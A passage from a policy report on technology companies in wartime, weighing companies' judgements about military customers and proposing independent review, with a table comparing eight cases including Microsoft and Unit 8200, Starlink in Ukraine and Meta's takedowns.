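The proposals mostly call for companies to make a narrower judgement, about how their own services are used. A company can decide that its storage holds unlawful surveillance data from evidence about its own service, without taking a view on whether Israel should be fighting in Gaza. Banks make comparable judgements about money laundering, under laws that specify what to look for. Technology companies largely lack such laws, so they write their own terms and apply them unevenly. A company that keeps serving a customer after credible evidence of abuse is also making a choice, although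 that choice is easier to defend as neutral than cutting the customer off.

States could take much of the burden off companies by legislating, but they are often the companies' customers. In 2024 Horowitz called on governments and the companies that support their armies to discuss the wartime risks with each other. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland are leading talks among some states on how humanitarian law applies to digital technology, according to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. In early December 2026 leaders were preparing to meet in Jordan to discuss protecting civilians in war, according to ICRC's *Global landmarks light up to symbolize red lines in war* (2026).

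Until states agree on rules, an independent reviewer could at least check a company's decisions. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts, and it has changed some outcomes even though Meta funds it. Cloud and AI companies have no equivalent for decisions about military customers. A small panel with security clearances could hear both the army and the people who say they were harmed, and publish its reasons as far as secrecy allows.

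### The eight cases compared

The table uses the four roles from the start of the report: tool, target, gatekeeper and carrier of posts.

| Case | Role | Who decided | On what information | Who bore the harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in the Gulf | Target | Iran's IRGC | No published evidence about the buildings | Bank and app users, and customers without copies elsewhere | Amazon suspended billing; compensation from Iran is very unlikely |
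| Russian and Ukrainian data centres | Target | Each side's military | Russia made unverified claims; Ukraine gave few details | Internet, email and payment users, and customers without backups | Repairs and partial data recovery |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Tool, then gatekeeper | Unit 8200 on the surveillance; Microsoft on the cut-off | Leaked documents, then Microsoft's business records | Palestinians whose calls the unit stored | Partial cut-off; complaints to European regulators |
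| Starlink in Ukraine | Tool and gatekeeper | Musk in 2022; disputed in 2026 | Never published | Ukrainian troops, and civilians under attack | Limits eased, then returned; questions from members of Congress |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Tool, with limits set by the supplier | Anthropic on its terms; Hegseth on the designation | A four-page case with no evidence of sabotage | Anthropic and its business customers | Two lawsuits with opposite results |
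| Sanctions on Nayara and the International Criminal Court | Gatekeeper | The EU and the US; companies interpreted the rules | Lists of names and ownership | Nayara, court officials and people from sanctioned countries | Nayara's lawsuit; American licences |
| Facebook in Ethiopia | Carrier | Facebook, through its ranking and moderation | Predicted reactions; reports that moderators acted on too late | Meareg Amare and his family | A Kenyan lawsuit that has not reached its substance |
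| Meta's takedowns in Ukraine and Gaza | Carrier and gatekeeper | Meta | Classifier scores, less reliable in Palestinian Arabic | People whose posts Meta wrongly removed, and targets of abuse it missed | Appeals, which sometimes failed; the Oversight Board |
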